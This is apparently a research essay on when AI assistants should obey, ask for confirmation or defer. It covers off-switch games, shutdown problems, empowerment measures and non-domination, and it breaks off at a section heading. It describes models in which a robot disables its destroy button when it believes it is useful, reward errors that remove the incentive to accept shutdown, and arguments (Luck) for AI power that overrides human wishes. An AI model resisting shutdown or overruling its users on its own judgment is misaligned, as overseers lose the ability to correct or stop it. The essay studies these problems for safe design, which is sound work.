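An assistant that obeys every request will also carry out mistaken ones. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares strict obedience with treating each order as evidence about what the person wants and acting on the best estimate. A robot that interprets orders this way does at least as well on average as an obedient one, provided its model of the person is accurate. Strict obedience is the best policy only for people who never give a wrong order. For example, a self-driving car should hand control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who turns on manual mode by accident.

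An interpreting robot with an inaccurate model can disobey far too often, because it follows an order only if some set of preferences in its model would make that order the best choice. Suppose an assistant's model includes a ticket's destination and flexibility but not its price, and assumes that everyone values flexibility at least a little. A refundable ticket to Lisbon then looks better than a non-refundable one for every possible traveler, so the assistant won't buy the cheaper ticket however often the user asks. Milli and colleagues found that robots obeyed too rarely when their models left out something people cared about, and obeyed more when their models included irrelevant features. They recommend erring on the side of obedience.

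Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) that a machine that always follows orders may be unsafe, but that people should sometimes reject a machine's refusal because machines can also be wrong. Asking for confirmation is a simple way to allow this. The assistant may object once, but it complies if the traveler repeats the request.

With a waiver, the assistant still can't buy a non-refundable ticket on its own initiative, but it can buy one if the traveler asks. The floor on the traveler's empowerment applies again when the assistant books the trip home. The waiver has to cover the results of the purchase as well as the purchase. Otherwise the traveler would still be below the floor the next morning, and the assistant would have a reason to cancel the ticket while the airline allows it.

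Treating silence as refusal is safe as long as waiting preserves the traveler's options. But if the eight refundable tickets expire at midnight unless someone extends them, an assistant that does nothing lets them all lapse. The designer therefore has to decide in advance what a traveler who doesn't reply is assumed to refuse. "Anything that leaves the traveler with fewer cities" would work better than "any action", because it includes letting the tickets expire.

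### How often to ask for confirmation

Heitzig and Potham work out the best number of confirmations in a small model. A person wants one of two actions, and each answer they give is wrong with probability $\epsilon$. The assistant asks $k$ times and acts if all the answers match. If they don't, it starts again. Each answer takes one time step, with the usual discount $\gamma$ per step. The person's goal-attainment capability is then:

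$$C_k = \frac{\gamma^k (1-\epsilon)^k}{1 - \gamma^k\,[\,1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k\,]}$$

The numerator is the discounted chance that all $k$ answers are right. The square brackets contain the chance that the answers differ and the assistant has to start again. With an error rate of 10 percent and a discount of 0.99, the formula gives these results:

| Matching answers required | Chance of the right action | Average number of answers | Capability |
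|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 4.1 | 0.958 |

Requiring two matching answers is best, so the assistant asks for confirmation once. A third answer would prevent too few additional mistakes to justify the extra time. If the person errs 1 percent of the time, the assistant should obey immediately, and at 30 percent it should require three matching answers. At 48 percent the best number falls back to two, because someone who errs that often rarely gives three matching answers. An assistant that maximizes ordinary empowerment has no reason to ask for confirmation.

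The model assumes that each mistake is independent of the last, which is reasonable for slips of the finger but not for misunderstandings. If 5 percent of travelers think the cheap ticket is refundable, they will confirm it however many times the assistant asks. Heitzig and Potham also note that delay lets a person keep their power to decide for longer. Their calculation leaves this out by having the assistant consider only the person's present power, so it doesn't show how often an assistant that also considered future power would ask.

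### Why the assistant makes binding commitments

In the confirmation model, the assistant commits to obeying before the person answers, and the ticket example shows why it may need to. Suppose a cheap non-refundable ticket is available for each of the eight cities, and being in a city with 200 euros left counts as a separate goal from just being there. If the assistant will buy whichever cheap ticket the traveler confirms, the traveler can reach 16 goals, which gives 4 bits of power. If it always refuses, the traveler can use only refundable tickets and reach eight goals. That gives 3 bits, so committing to obey adds 1 bit.

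But once the traveler confirms Lisbon, keeping the promise lowers their power. Buying the ticket leaves them two goals, or 1 bit, while refusing leaves at least 3 bits. An assistant free to reconsider at that point would refuse, and a traveler who expected this would never have had the fourth bit.

In a related result, Heitzig and Potham prove that when an assistant commits to what it would do anyway, it never lowers people's power and usually raises it, because people plan better when they know how the assistant will react. The proof covers one perfectly rational person who trusts that the commitment is binding. Since a full policy would be too complicated to explain, they suggest giving the person a few buttons, each committing the assistant to a policy that serves a group of similar goals.

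### Accepting a pause but resisting destruction

An assistant that obeys because obedience empowers people has less reason to obey an order that permanently ends its help. In Heitzig and Potham's model of a robot with two buttons, a working pause button gives the person 1 bit of power, and a working destroy button gives them another bit. The robot weighs these bits against the power the person would lose without its help.

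In one simulation, the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves the pause button working if it expects a press in fewer than about one step in 11, and it disables the destroy button unless a press is very unlikely. The appendix derives these limits with a different formula from the main text, but the main text's formula gives the same pattern. Suppose the robot's help is worth 2 bits, the discount is 0.99 and the parameters for aversion to inequality and uncertainty are all 1. The robot then accepts a pause button if the chance of a press is below about one in three per step. If it expects a pause in one step out of ten, it accepts a destroy button only if the chance of a press is below about one in 1,000.

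The robot's deference therefore depends on how useful it believes it is. The model assumes that the robot's help increases the person's power, but someone who wants to destroy a robot may well believe that it reduces their power. A robot that wrongly believed it was useful would still disable the button.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the shutdown problem, the task of building agents that accept shutdown, relative to particular circumstances, because people may want different behavior in different situations. By that standard, Heitzig and Potham's robot succeeds where a short pause is enough and fails where people need to shut it down permanently. Deference derived from empowerment is incomplete, so a designer who wants people to always be able to switch the assistant off has to add a separate rule that guarantees it.

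Heitzig and Potham also suggest having the robot assume a small chance that it will become corrupted and start minimizing human power. They propose this to reduce people's dependence on the robot and protect them if it fails. The assumption might also give the robot a reason to leave the destroy button working, but they have not tested this.

### When uncertainty gives an assistant a reason to ask

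Deference can also come from uncertainty about what the person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. The robot is designed to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain whether the action would help or harm them. If the person always approves good actions and rejects bad ones, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot gives some probability to both help and harm.

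Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend this to any belief and any pattern of human error. The expected value of asking is:

$$V_{\text{ask}} = p\, r_{+}\, g \;-\; (1-p)(1-r_{-})\,\ell$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the action is good, $g$ the average benefit if it is, and $\ell$ the average harm if it isn't. The person approves a good action with probability $r_{+}$ and rejects a bad one with probability $r_{-}$. The robot asks for permission when $V_{\text{ask}}$ is higher than both $pg - (1-p)\ell$, the value of acting without permission, and 0, the value of switching itself off.

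*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. An unsure assistant believes the booking's value to the user is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, while a confident one believes it lies between −10 and 90. The last column applies Wängberg and colleagues' formula to a user who makes the wrong choice 10 percent of the time.

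| Assistant | Books without asking | Asks a user who never errs | Asks a user who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (−40 to 60) | 10 | 18 | 15.4 |
| Confident (−10 to 90) | 40 | 40.5 | 36.4 |

The unsure assistant asks both users, but the confident one asks only the user who never errs. The confident assistant stops asking when the user's error rate is just over 1 percent, and the unsure one stops at about 31 percent. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that an assistant defers to a person who is not fully rational only if the assistant is uncertain.

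An assistant is sometimes right not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But an assistant's confidence can be misplaced. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in the assistant's reward model, such as a programmer's mistake, can remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. Designers could make the assistant less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, because it can no longer tell which actions are worth proposing.

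The assistant may also see no value in the person's answer. The original result relies on a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth points out that this can fail for agents that give extra weight to the worst outcome, and for agents that aren't certain they will update their beliefs correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves mention another gap. An assistant with other ways to learn what the person wants might disable its off switch, learn what they want, and only then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that no result yet settles whether training an AI to defer makes the deference stable.

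None of this helps an assistant that maximizes only empowerment, because its objective doesn't depend on what the traveler wants. The assistant needs either an explicit override rule or a hybrid objective that includes inferred goals.

### What makes consent valid

Consent justifies an override only to the extent that the consent is valid. Philosophers have examined what makes consent valid in debates about paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that if someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, others may pull them back, because they do not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, others should warn them and let them decide.

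Joel Feinberg later distinguished soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism permits interfering with a choice that isn't voluntary enough, or interfering briefly to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism also permits overruling informed, voluntary choices. Asking the traveler to confirm Lisbon is soft paternalism, while refusing the ticket to someone who understands what they are giving up is hard.

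Consent requires information, which a repeated "Are you sure?" does not provide. The assistant should say that the ticket is non-refundable and that buying it means giving up seven other cities. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows how missing information can undermine deference even when the person is perfectly rational. In its example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code works on. The right code has a payoff of 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one, while the wrong code has a payoff of −5 on the old version and −1 on the new one.

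If the assistant always asks for permission without saying which version its code is for, the user does best to approve only when running the new version, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs old-version code without permission and asks only about new-version code, the average rises to 1.75, so the best policy bypasses the user. But if the assistant tells the user which version the code is for, the user can approve exactly the right cases, and the average is 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when the assistant can share everything it has observed, the person can make every decision without any loss. Limited communication is less reliable and can even make the assistant ask less often.

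Consent also requires competence. An assistant that judged competence by the choice itself could dismiss any request it disagreed with. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, an unwise decision does not by itself show that someone lacks capacity. The test is whether they can understand, remember and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision. An assistant could similarly test understanding by asking the traveler what happens to the ticket if they change their mind, instead of judging whether Lisbon is worth the money.

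Asking for confirmation does little to protect travelers from pressure. A traveler whose employer insists on Lisbon will say yes every time, and so will a traveler whom the assistant has manipulated into making the request. The assistant can also create pressure by repeating a proposal after a refusal. If a traveler says yes by mistake 10 percent of the time, there is a 52 percent chance of at least one mistaken yes across seven separate proposals. The assistant should therefore not repeat a refused proposal unless the traveler raises the subject again or the offer changes.

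People can waive only their own protection. If one partner asks for two non-refundable tickets, the other partner's floor still applies until that person agrees too. The assistant cannot ask every stranger who might need a seat for consent, so a fixed minimum has to protect them instead. An assistant that obeyed every request would also help a user disempower other people. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that reversing one sign in its objective would produce an assistant that minimizes a person's empowerment, which someone could use against political opponents.

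Consent is harder to rely on when it also binds a later self, as when a purchase on Monday binds the traveler on Friday. Giving the later self a veto would rule out every commitment, including having a child. Mill rejected selling oneself into slavery because it uses freedom once to give up all later freedom. From this case, Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) derived the narrow principle that others may interfere with a person's choice to preserve a wider range of freedom for that person. If the assistant applied this principle to every decision, it would again refuse to buy the ticket to Lisbon, so the principle makes sense only as a limit in extreme cases.

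This is a good reason to limit each waiver to one decision. The traveler can give up seven cities today, but if they tell the assistant never to object again, they also give up the protection for every later choice. Some people have good reasons to bind their later selves, such as wanting help sticking to a diet. A designer could allow these longer waivers if they have an end date.

### What language models do with such requests

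*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 25 language models support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to shape their future through their own actions. The benchmark has 3,000 simulated user messages, 500 for each of six behaviors. OpenAI's o3 model graded the responses by subtracting points for specific faults.

| Behavior | Average score |
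|---|---|
| Avoiding value manipulation | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% |

To check o3's grading, 468 people assessed 900 of the responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while individual raters' agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. The automatic grades are therefore reasonable compared with those of individual raters, but people disagree a great deal about what supports agency.

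Two of the behaviors require a model to treat users' wishes in opposite ways. In the tests on important decisions, users ask the model to make a major life choice for them, explain why it should, and say they will act on the answer. A model does well if it leaves the decision to them. In the tests on value manipulation, users have an unusual priority, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with something conventional like money. A model does well if it accepts the priority and helps.

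| Developer | Leaving important decisions to the user | Avoiding value manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 59.5% | 25.1% |
| Meta | 30.3% | 56.2% |
| xAI | 17.8% | 52.0% |

Among the developers compared, Anthropic's models were the best at leaving decisions to users and the worst at accepting unusual values, while xAI's were the worst at leaving decisions to users. A general tendency to push back helps an assistant leave decisions to users but makes it less accepting of their unusual values. An assistant needs to distinguish a traveler who wants Lisbon for an odd reason from one who wants the assistant to choose a city for them.

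The benchmark also faults an assistant for making the user's decision even when the user has explicitly asked it to, so an assistant that obeyed every request would score badly. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that such judgments are subjective and advise developers not to use the scores as targets. Each test consists of a single message, so the results don't show what a model would do if the user confirmed the request.

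The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe today's newest assistants, but they show how quickly these behaviors can change. Twelve of the older models scored below 10 percent on asking clarifying questions, while four of the newest models tested scored between 62 and 81 percent. Over the same period, Anthropic's scores for maintaining social boundaries fell from about 90 percent for the Claude 3.5 models to between 12 and 24 percent for the Claude 4 models.

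## Non-domination as an alternative to counting options

An override rule gives the traveler the final decision only while the assistant follows the rule. Suppose the assistant keeps the eight refundable tickets in its own account and can cancel seven of them at any moment. As long as it doesn't, the traveler can fly to any of eight cities and has 3 bits of empowerment, the same as if they held the tickets. Some philosophers think the main problem with the traveler's position is that someone else can end the choice at will, which this count doesn't measure.

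The idea goes back to ancient Rome, where *dominatio* meant a master's relationship to a slave. A kind master might let a slave do almost anything, but the slave was still unfree, because everything depended on the master's permission. Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to revive this view, describes freedom as non-domination.

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) defines domination in terms of interference. One agent interferes in another's choice by removing an option, replacing it (for example by adding a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. The assistant could cancel the ticket to Oslo, add a fee, falsely tell the traveler that the flight is full, or threaten any of these if the traveler complains. An agent dominates someone if it has the power to interfere more or less at will, even if it never does. An employer who could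 fire employees for their political opinions dominates them even while letting them say whatever they like.

### Preferences, doors and doorkeepers

Pettit reaches this view through two weaker ones. His lecture *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom* (2009) begins with Thomas Hobbes, who thought people are free if nothing stops them from doing what they want to do. John Bramhall, a critic of Hobbes, asked about a man who is deciding whether to play tennis and doesn't know that someone has shut the door of the court. Hobbes replied that the shut door is no obstacle until the man wants to play. By this standard, a traveler who wants to go only to Lisbon loses no freedom when the assistant cancels the other seven tickets.

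Isaiah Berlin rejected the view that freedom means being able to do what one wants, because it would let people free themselves by changing what they want. A prisoner who learned to like the cell would count as free. Berlin therefore compared freedom to a set of doors and held that all of them must be open, including those the person will never use.

Pettit uses a similar argument against Berlin. Suppose a doorkeeper is inclined to close one of the doors. If open doors were enough for freedom, a person could become free by flattering the doorkeeper into leaving it open. Pettit finds this as absurd as the contented prisoner, and concludes that freedom requires that no doorkeeper have the power to close a door at will. He adds that Berlin wanted everyone to have an area of life in which they are their own master, and that doors kept open by someone else's goodwill do not provide one. His example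 is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose freedom depends on her husband's goodwill.

The three views differ on which probabilities of interference must be low. Suppose the assistant blocks 90 percent of attempts to fly to Oslo and none of the attempts to fly to Lisbon.

| View | What has to be low | How the traveler could seem to become free |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | The chance of interference with the option the person actually picks | Stop wanting Oslo |
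| Berlin | The chance of interference with each option, whether or not they pick it | Flatter the assistant until it allows Oslo |
| Pettit | The same chances, both while the other party is friendly and if it turns hostile | Only by ending the assistant's power to block Oslo |

If the traveler is equally likely to pick either city, the Hobbesian figure is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. It falls to 0 if they give up on Oslo, although the assistant hasn't changed.

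Goal inference resembles Hobbes's view of freedom because it is meant to get the person what they want, while empowerment resembles Berlin's because it counts every option open to them. Neither depends on who controls those options.

### Guaranteed options in the ticket example

A simple way to include control is to count guaranteed options, the outcomes the traveler can secure whatever the assistant does. If the assistant can cancel every ticket except the one to Lisbon, only Lisbon is guaranteed. The traveler has 3 bits given how the assistant currently behaves, but only $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits guaranteed. If the assistant could choose which seven tickets to cancel, the traveler couldn't count on any particular city.

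An assistant that simply maximized guaranteed options would still block commitments. Once the traveler held all eight tickets securely, buying the non-refundable ticket to Lisbon would lower the guarantee from 3 bits to 0, so the assistant would refuse. Non-domination avoids this problem if the designer treats it as a limit on the assistant's power instead of a quantity to maximize. *The Republican Dilemma* (Moen, 2020) describes Pettit's ideal as robust protection from interference that a person has not instructed. A traveler who instructs the assistant to buy the ticket gives up the other seven cities by choice, so the purchase does not violate that ideal.

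### Does counting likely interference capture the same thing?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that counting options can explain what is wrong with domination, as long as the count includes interference that might happen. Carter and Kramer (2008) describe a view on which a person is unfree to do something if and only if other people's conduct or dispositions prevent it. The person's preferences make no difference, so a contented prisoner is still unfree.

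*The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* (Carter and Shnayderman, 2018) explains how this applies to someone who avoids interference by pleasing a powerful person. The count should cover combinations of actions, because a person may be able to do two things separately but not together. Suppose a traveler can fly to any of eight cities, but the assistant will cancel the tickets to all of them except Lisbon if the traveler criticizes it. With secure tickets, the traveler would have 16 combinations, since they could criticize or stay silent and then fly to any of the eight cities. Under the threat, they have nine, because they can fly to all eight cities if they stay silent but only to Lisbon if they criticize. That is 3.17 bits instead of 4, so the need to please the assistant already lowers the count.

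A kind master who demands no flattery is a harder case. Here the count gives an option less weight the more likely interference is if the person tries to use it. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power also gives unreliable options less weight. With an exponent of 2 and a Lisbon ticket that is never blocked, the traveler has 1.46 bits if the assistant blocks half of all attempts to use the other seven tickets, and 2.74 bits if it blocks one in ten. If it blocks one in 1,000, the traveler has almost exactly 3 bits, with almost no loss.

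Pettit answers that the loss should not disappear. The chance of interference may be low only because the assistant is friendly, but for the person to be free, it has to stay low even if the assistant turns hostile. For Pettit, a slave is unfree because of their status, whatever the master's mood. Carter and Kramer accept that, on their account, the slave's unfreedom depends on how likely interference is. They reply that if interference really were that unlikely, the person would have no reason to live in fear or to call themselves unfree.

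Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, argues that both sides are wrong to concede that a master could avoid interfering with a slave. A prison wall interferes with a prisoner who sits still, and a law against painting houses white interferes with people before any police officer enforces it. In the same way, Goldwater argues, a master interferes with a slave all the time. The comparison with a wall works well for an assistant that would block a trip to Oslo, but it seems weaker for one that would allow the trip, because a wall stops everyone who tries to walk through it.

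Pettit's position also has a problem. Carter and Shnayderman object that if the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, nobody is ever free, because a group might always take over the state and rule as it liked. Their strongest criticism is of Christian List and Laura Valentini, who count possible interference as a loss of freedom even when the person responsible could not get away with it. On that view, a man whose wife could stab him while he naps is as unfree as a slave with a kind master. Pettit can reject this comparison because the wife could not act with impunity, but the possibility of a state takeover is still a problem for him.

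In the 2026 paper, Pettit requires only adequate security, not absolute security. Security is adequate when it passes what Pettit calls the eyeball test, meaning that people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the other's power to interfere. Pettit allows that social norms can provide some of this security. But adequacy is a matter of degree, which brings Pettit closer to those who count probabilities. Moen goes further and argues that any policy giving people the protection Pettit requires also promotes freedom as Carter and Kramer define it. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit faces a dilemma, and that one of the two options is to concede that domination doesn't limit people's freedom if they regard it as consistent with their own best interests. Many users of a helpful assistant would probably regard its power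 that way.

For a designer, the dispute matters less than how well anyone can estimate the chance of interference. A record of 100,000 trips without a wrongful cancellation is good evidence about an assistant's current version but little evidence about the next one, which may reach every user on the same day. Checking which tickets the assistant has permission to cancel is easier than predicting whether it will cancel them, so guaranteed options are useful even to a designer who agrees with Carter and Kramer.

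### Oberman's guaranteed value

Oberman turns Pettit's idea into a formula for AI systems that can only give advice:

$$W_u(x,\varepsilon) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{\sigma}\, V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon)$$

Here $x$ is the person's situation, $\varepsilon$ is the share of the time they follow the advice, and $u$ is a description of what they value. $V$ is the total discounted value they get from their own plan $\pi$ when the adviser sends messages according to its policy $\sigma$. $W$ is the value they can guarantee by choosing the plan that does best against the worst messages the adviser could send.

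In Oberman's smallest example, a person chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 to them and an easy one worth 0. Alone, they always choose the hard task. If they follow advice 20 percent of the time, they can guarantee only 0.8 per round, because an adviser could steer them to the easy task in those rounds. An adviser that always recommends the hard task leaves them with the full 1 in practice, but the guarantee is still 0.8. Oberman writes that "[k]indness does not restore the guarantee," because the person could not resist if the adviser stopped being kind.

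Oberman proves that as reliance grows, the guarantee falls or stays the same for every $u$. The proof assumes that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do alone. An adviser with more influence can then imitate one with less by recommending, in the extra rounds, what the person was going to do anyway, so more influence never improves the worst case. The assumption is necessary because more influence would hinder an adviser that could only recommend the easy task but aimed to get the person to do the hard one.

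The same assumption gives a limit on the loss:

$$0 \le V_u^{\text{alone}}(x) - W_u(x,\varepsilon) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With a discount of $\gamma = 0.9$, the most anyone can get is 10. If the person follows advice only 5 percent of the time, the limit on the loss is 0.05/0.01 = 5, or half of that maximum. The loss can be this large because one bad piece of advice may put someone in a situation they can't leave. In the task example, a mistake affects only one round, so the loss with the same reliance is 0.5. The limit is loose in that case, but it shows that a small amount of influence can still do harm.

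The formula measures value rather than bits, and gives a separate number for each thing a person might want. It also applies to an assistant that can act, if $\sigma$ stands for the assistant's actions. The traveler whose assistant can cancel everything except Lisbon is then guaranteed 1 if being in Lisbon is worth 1 and everything else 0, but is guaranteed 0 if only Oslo has value. One situation gives more power than another if its guarantee is at least as high for every $u$ and higher for some. Unlike empowerment, this comparison doesn't treat any two cities as equal to any other two, but it often can't rank two situations. For example, it can't rank secure tickets to Lisbon and Oslo against secure tickets to Athens and Prague.

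Oberman uses what the person originally valued to get a single number. An outside analyst may be able to assume those values, but an assistant calculating the number would need to know what its user wants, which reintroduces goal inference.

Several simplifications affect the result:

- People either follow the advice or do what they would have done without it. They can't use it to form a plan of their own, for example by inferring from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead. Oberman shows that someone who can do this is guaranteed at least as much, so the formula may overstate the loss.
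- Reliance stays fixed within each calculation, although Oberman studies elsewhere in the paper how advisers build it up.
- Changing wants and fading skills, which Oberman's model leaves out, could both reduce a person's control without lowering the measured guarantee.

### Would a friendly superintelligence dominate people?

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) is the most far-reaching application of the argument against kind masters. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Much AI safety research aims to ensure that an AI far more intelligent than people would be friendly to them. Sparrow replies that people kept by a friendly AI would still be pets.

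Sparrow thinks that asking people what they want before acting would not be enough for a friendly AI to leave them free, because power is compatible with freedom only if people can stop it when they are not convinced. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but people usually assume that nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. People would depend on the AI's will as long as it could harm them if it wanted to, even if they knew it never would want to. For them to be free, the AI would have to be unable to act against their interests, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could build in such a limit. If someone did, making the AI's motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of people's interests. Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, the loss of freedom is a strong reason to stop the research that might produce it.

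Luck (2024) replied in the same journal, *AI & Society*, with *Freedom, AI and God*. In Luck's restatement of the argument, people should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them, so they should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. Luck tests the last step by replacing the AI with God. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could also interfere at will, and nobody could overthrow such a God or meet one as an equal. Luck finds no difference that would exempt God from the argument, so anyone who accepts it should also hope that God does not exist.

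Luck avoids this conclusion by changing the first step of the argument. People should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate them for the right reasons. Luck imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack any alien civilization that has a superintelligent AI or is close to having one. An AI that could stop the attack would be better than one that could never act against human wishes. Parents also dominate their children, and children would be worse off if their parents had no power to do so. Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

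On this reply, the AI would dominate people, but that is not always bad. Luck's galactic example is about protecting third parties, so it gives little reason for an assistant to have uncontrolled power over its user's own travel plans. But it does show a difficulty with guaranteeing that users can always overrule their assistant, since the guarantee also protects users who want to harm someone else. Pettit's usual solution is to put power under rules that people can challenge, as with courts and police. That would not help in Luck's example, where everyone who could bring a challenge supports the attack.

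Sparrow's argument also depends on the AI being too powerful to remove. People can switch off or replace an ordinary assistant, so how much it dominates them depends largely on its design.

### What non-domination requires of an assistant

The definition of domination implies four requirements: the user must be able to withdraw the assistant's powers, the assistant must be unable to break its commitments on its own, users must be able to appeal its decisions to someone who can reverse them, and they must have an alternative they can actually use. The table starts with the assistant that can cancel every ticket except the one to Lisbon and shows how different arrangements change the guarantee. In every row, the traveler has at least 3 bits of ordinary empowerment as long as the assistant behaves well, so that measure gives the designer little reason to prefer one arrangement to another.

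| Arrangement | Guaranteed cities | Guaranteed bits |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can cancel seven tickets immediately | 1 | 0 |
| The traveler can withdraw this permission, but cancellations are immediate | 1 | 0 |
| Cancellations take a day, and the traveler can stop them | 8, if they see the notice in time | 3 |
| The airline cancels only with a code that the traveler keeps | 8 | 3 |
| An independent reviewer can restore tickets | 8, if the review is fair and ends before departure | 3 |
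| Another agency offers tickets to Lisbon and three of the other cities | 4, if the traveler can afford and book them | 2 |

The second row shows why a right to withdraw powers is not enough. The traveler will probably use it only after losing the first ticket, and the assistant could cancel all seven in the same second. A delay prevents only the losses that the traveler notices in time.

The code in the fourth row makes a promise binding. Heitzig and Potham's assistant gains from making commitments because people can plan around them, but a commitment the assistant could drop at will would not count toward the guarantee. Someone else, in this case the airline, has to enforce it. The code would not prevent all four kinds of interference, because the assistant could still falsely say the flight to Oslo is full. To prevent that, the traveler needs a way to check flights that doesn't go through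 the assistant.

Sparrow follows Pettit in holding that interference stops being arbitrary only if people can effectively contest it. An assistant that reconsidered its own refusals would not meet this standard, because it would still make the final decision. The standard requires an independent reviewer with the power to restore the ticket.

The last row depends on the traveler's skills as well as the market, so the designer also needs to check that users can still book a trip alone. The eyeball test suggests also checking whether users have any good reason to fear complaining about the assistant or leaving it.

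No published experiment appears to have trained or tested an assistant on guaranteed options. Researchers could run a simple version in Disempower-Grid by comparing what the user can reach with a helpful assistant and with one that uses the same moves to obstruct the user.

### What the guarantee costs

An assistant that can't interfere is often less able to help. Suppose an airline cancels the traveler's flight at 3 a.m. and the last seat on another flight is available for an hour. An assistant with full control can switch the booking immediately, while one that needs the traveler's code has to wake them up. If travelers answer within the hour 60 percent of the time, the second assistant loses the seat the other 40 percent of the time.

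The guarantee is also too pessimistic to rank many ordinary designs. An assistant that wrongly cancels one ticket in 1,000 and one that wrongly cancels half of them both leave the traveler with 0 guaranteed bits if they have the same permissions. A small power can even lower the guarantee more than a large one. An assistant that can cancel only one ticket, but can choose which, can always cancel the one the traveler is about to use, so no particular city is guaranteed. Most people would still prefer it to an assistant that can cancel seven fixed tickets.

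A designer could relax the worst-case assumption by supposing, say, a 1 percent chance that the assistant turns hostile. The guarantee then becomes another probability-weighted count, the approach Carter and Kramer defend and Pettit rejects. A better compromise is to use the guarantee only as a minimum requirement and judge the assistant's usual conduct separately.

Pettit's own theory suggests that the minimum should cover basic liberties, such as moving home, associating with others and managing one's own affairs, and ignore differences that don't matter to people, such as whether they send an opinion to a newspaper by letter or email. The designer might therefore secure the tickets home and to a city with a dialysis clinic and let the assistant manage the other six. This makes the guarantee easier to provide and keeps trivial options from counting towards it. But the designer again has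 to decide which choices are important, and Pettit leaves the details to law, technology and culture.

A guarantee against the assistant may just move power to someone else. If the traveler types the cancellation code into an app, the developer can release an update that copies it. The traveler then has 3 bits against the assistant alone but 0 against the developer. The developer is the more obvious dominator under Pettit's definition, which requires a dominating agent to know about its power. An assistant might have a permission that never affects its decisions, while the company that granted the permission knows what it allows.

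Keeping the code with an independent body would help, but that body would have power over the traveler and would need its own checks. Oberman points out that the people who run such institutions use AI advisers too, so limits from outside may not stay independent. Some of the money for research on friendly AI comes from organizations that already have great power over the people who use their products, and a serious concern with domination would apply to them too. Sparrow suspects that this is partly why the research concentrates on an AI's goals instead of its power.

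## How hybrids compare with learning preferences directly

Any design that gives empowerment its own term in the objective faces the same objection. If an assistant in an assistance game has the right probabilities for what people want, an accurate model of how they behave, and enough computing power to plan perfectly, it already gives people the most benefit possible on average. By that standard, adding an empowerment term can't improve the assistant and may make it worse.

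Suppose the traveler knows where they want to go, but the assistant can't reach them until Friday and has to decide today. A non-refundable ticket is worth 1 to the traveler if it's to the right city and 0 if it's to the wrong one. Keeping the eight refundable tickets is worth 0.8, because they would get the traveler to the right city but cost more. The assistant should buy the non-refundable ticket to Lisbon only if the probability that the traveler wants to go there is above 0.8.

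It keeps all eight tickets at 0.7, even without a bonus, and buys at 0.9. With a bonus of 0.2 per bit, keeping the tickets would score 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so it would no longer buy at 0.9, and the traveler would lose 0.1 on average.

To put this generally, let $J$ be the average benefit of a policy and $\mathcal{E}$ the empowerment it gives the person. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy for $J$ alone and $\pi_c$ the best for $J + c\,\mathcal{E}$, then:

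$$0 \le J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_c) \le c\,\big(\mathcal{E}(\pi_c) - \mathcal{E}(\pi^*)\big)$$

The left side holds because $\pi^*$ has the highest possible benefit. The right side holds because $\pi_c$ has the higher combined score, so its extra bonus must be at least as large as the benefit it loses. In the example, the loss is at most 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. A small coefficient keeps the loss small, but $\pi_c$ still can't exceed $\pi^*$ on benefit.

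An empowerment term can therefore help only if the assistant's models are wrong, if it can't compute the best plan, or if options are valuable in themselves.

### When the models are wrong

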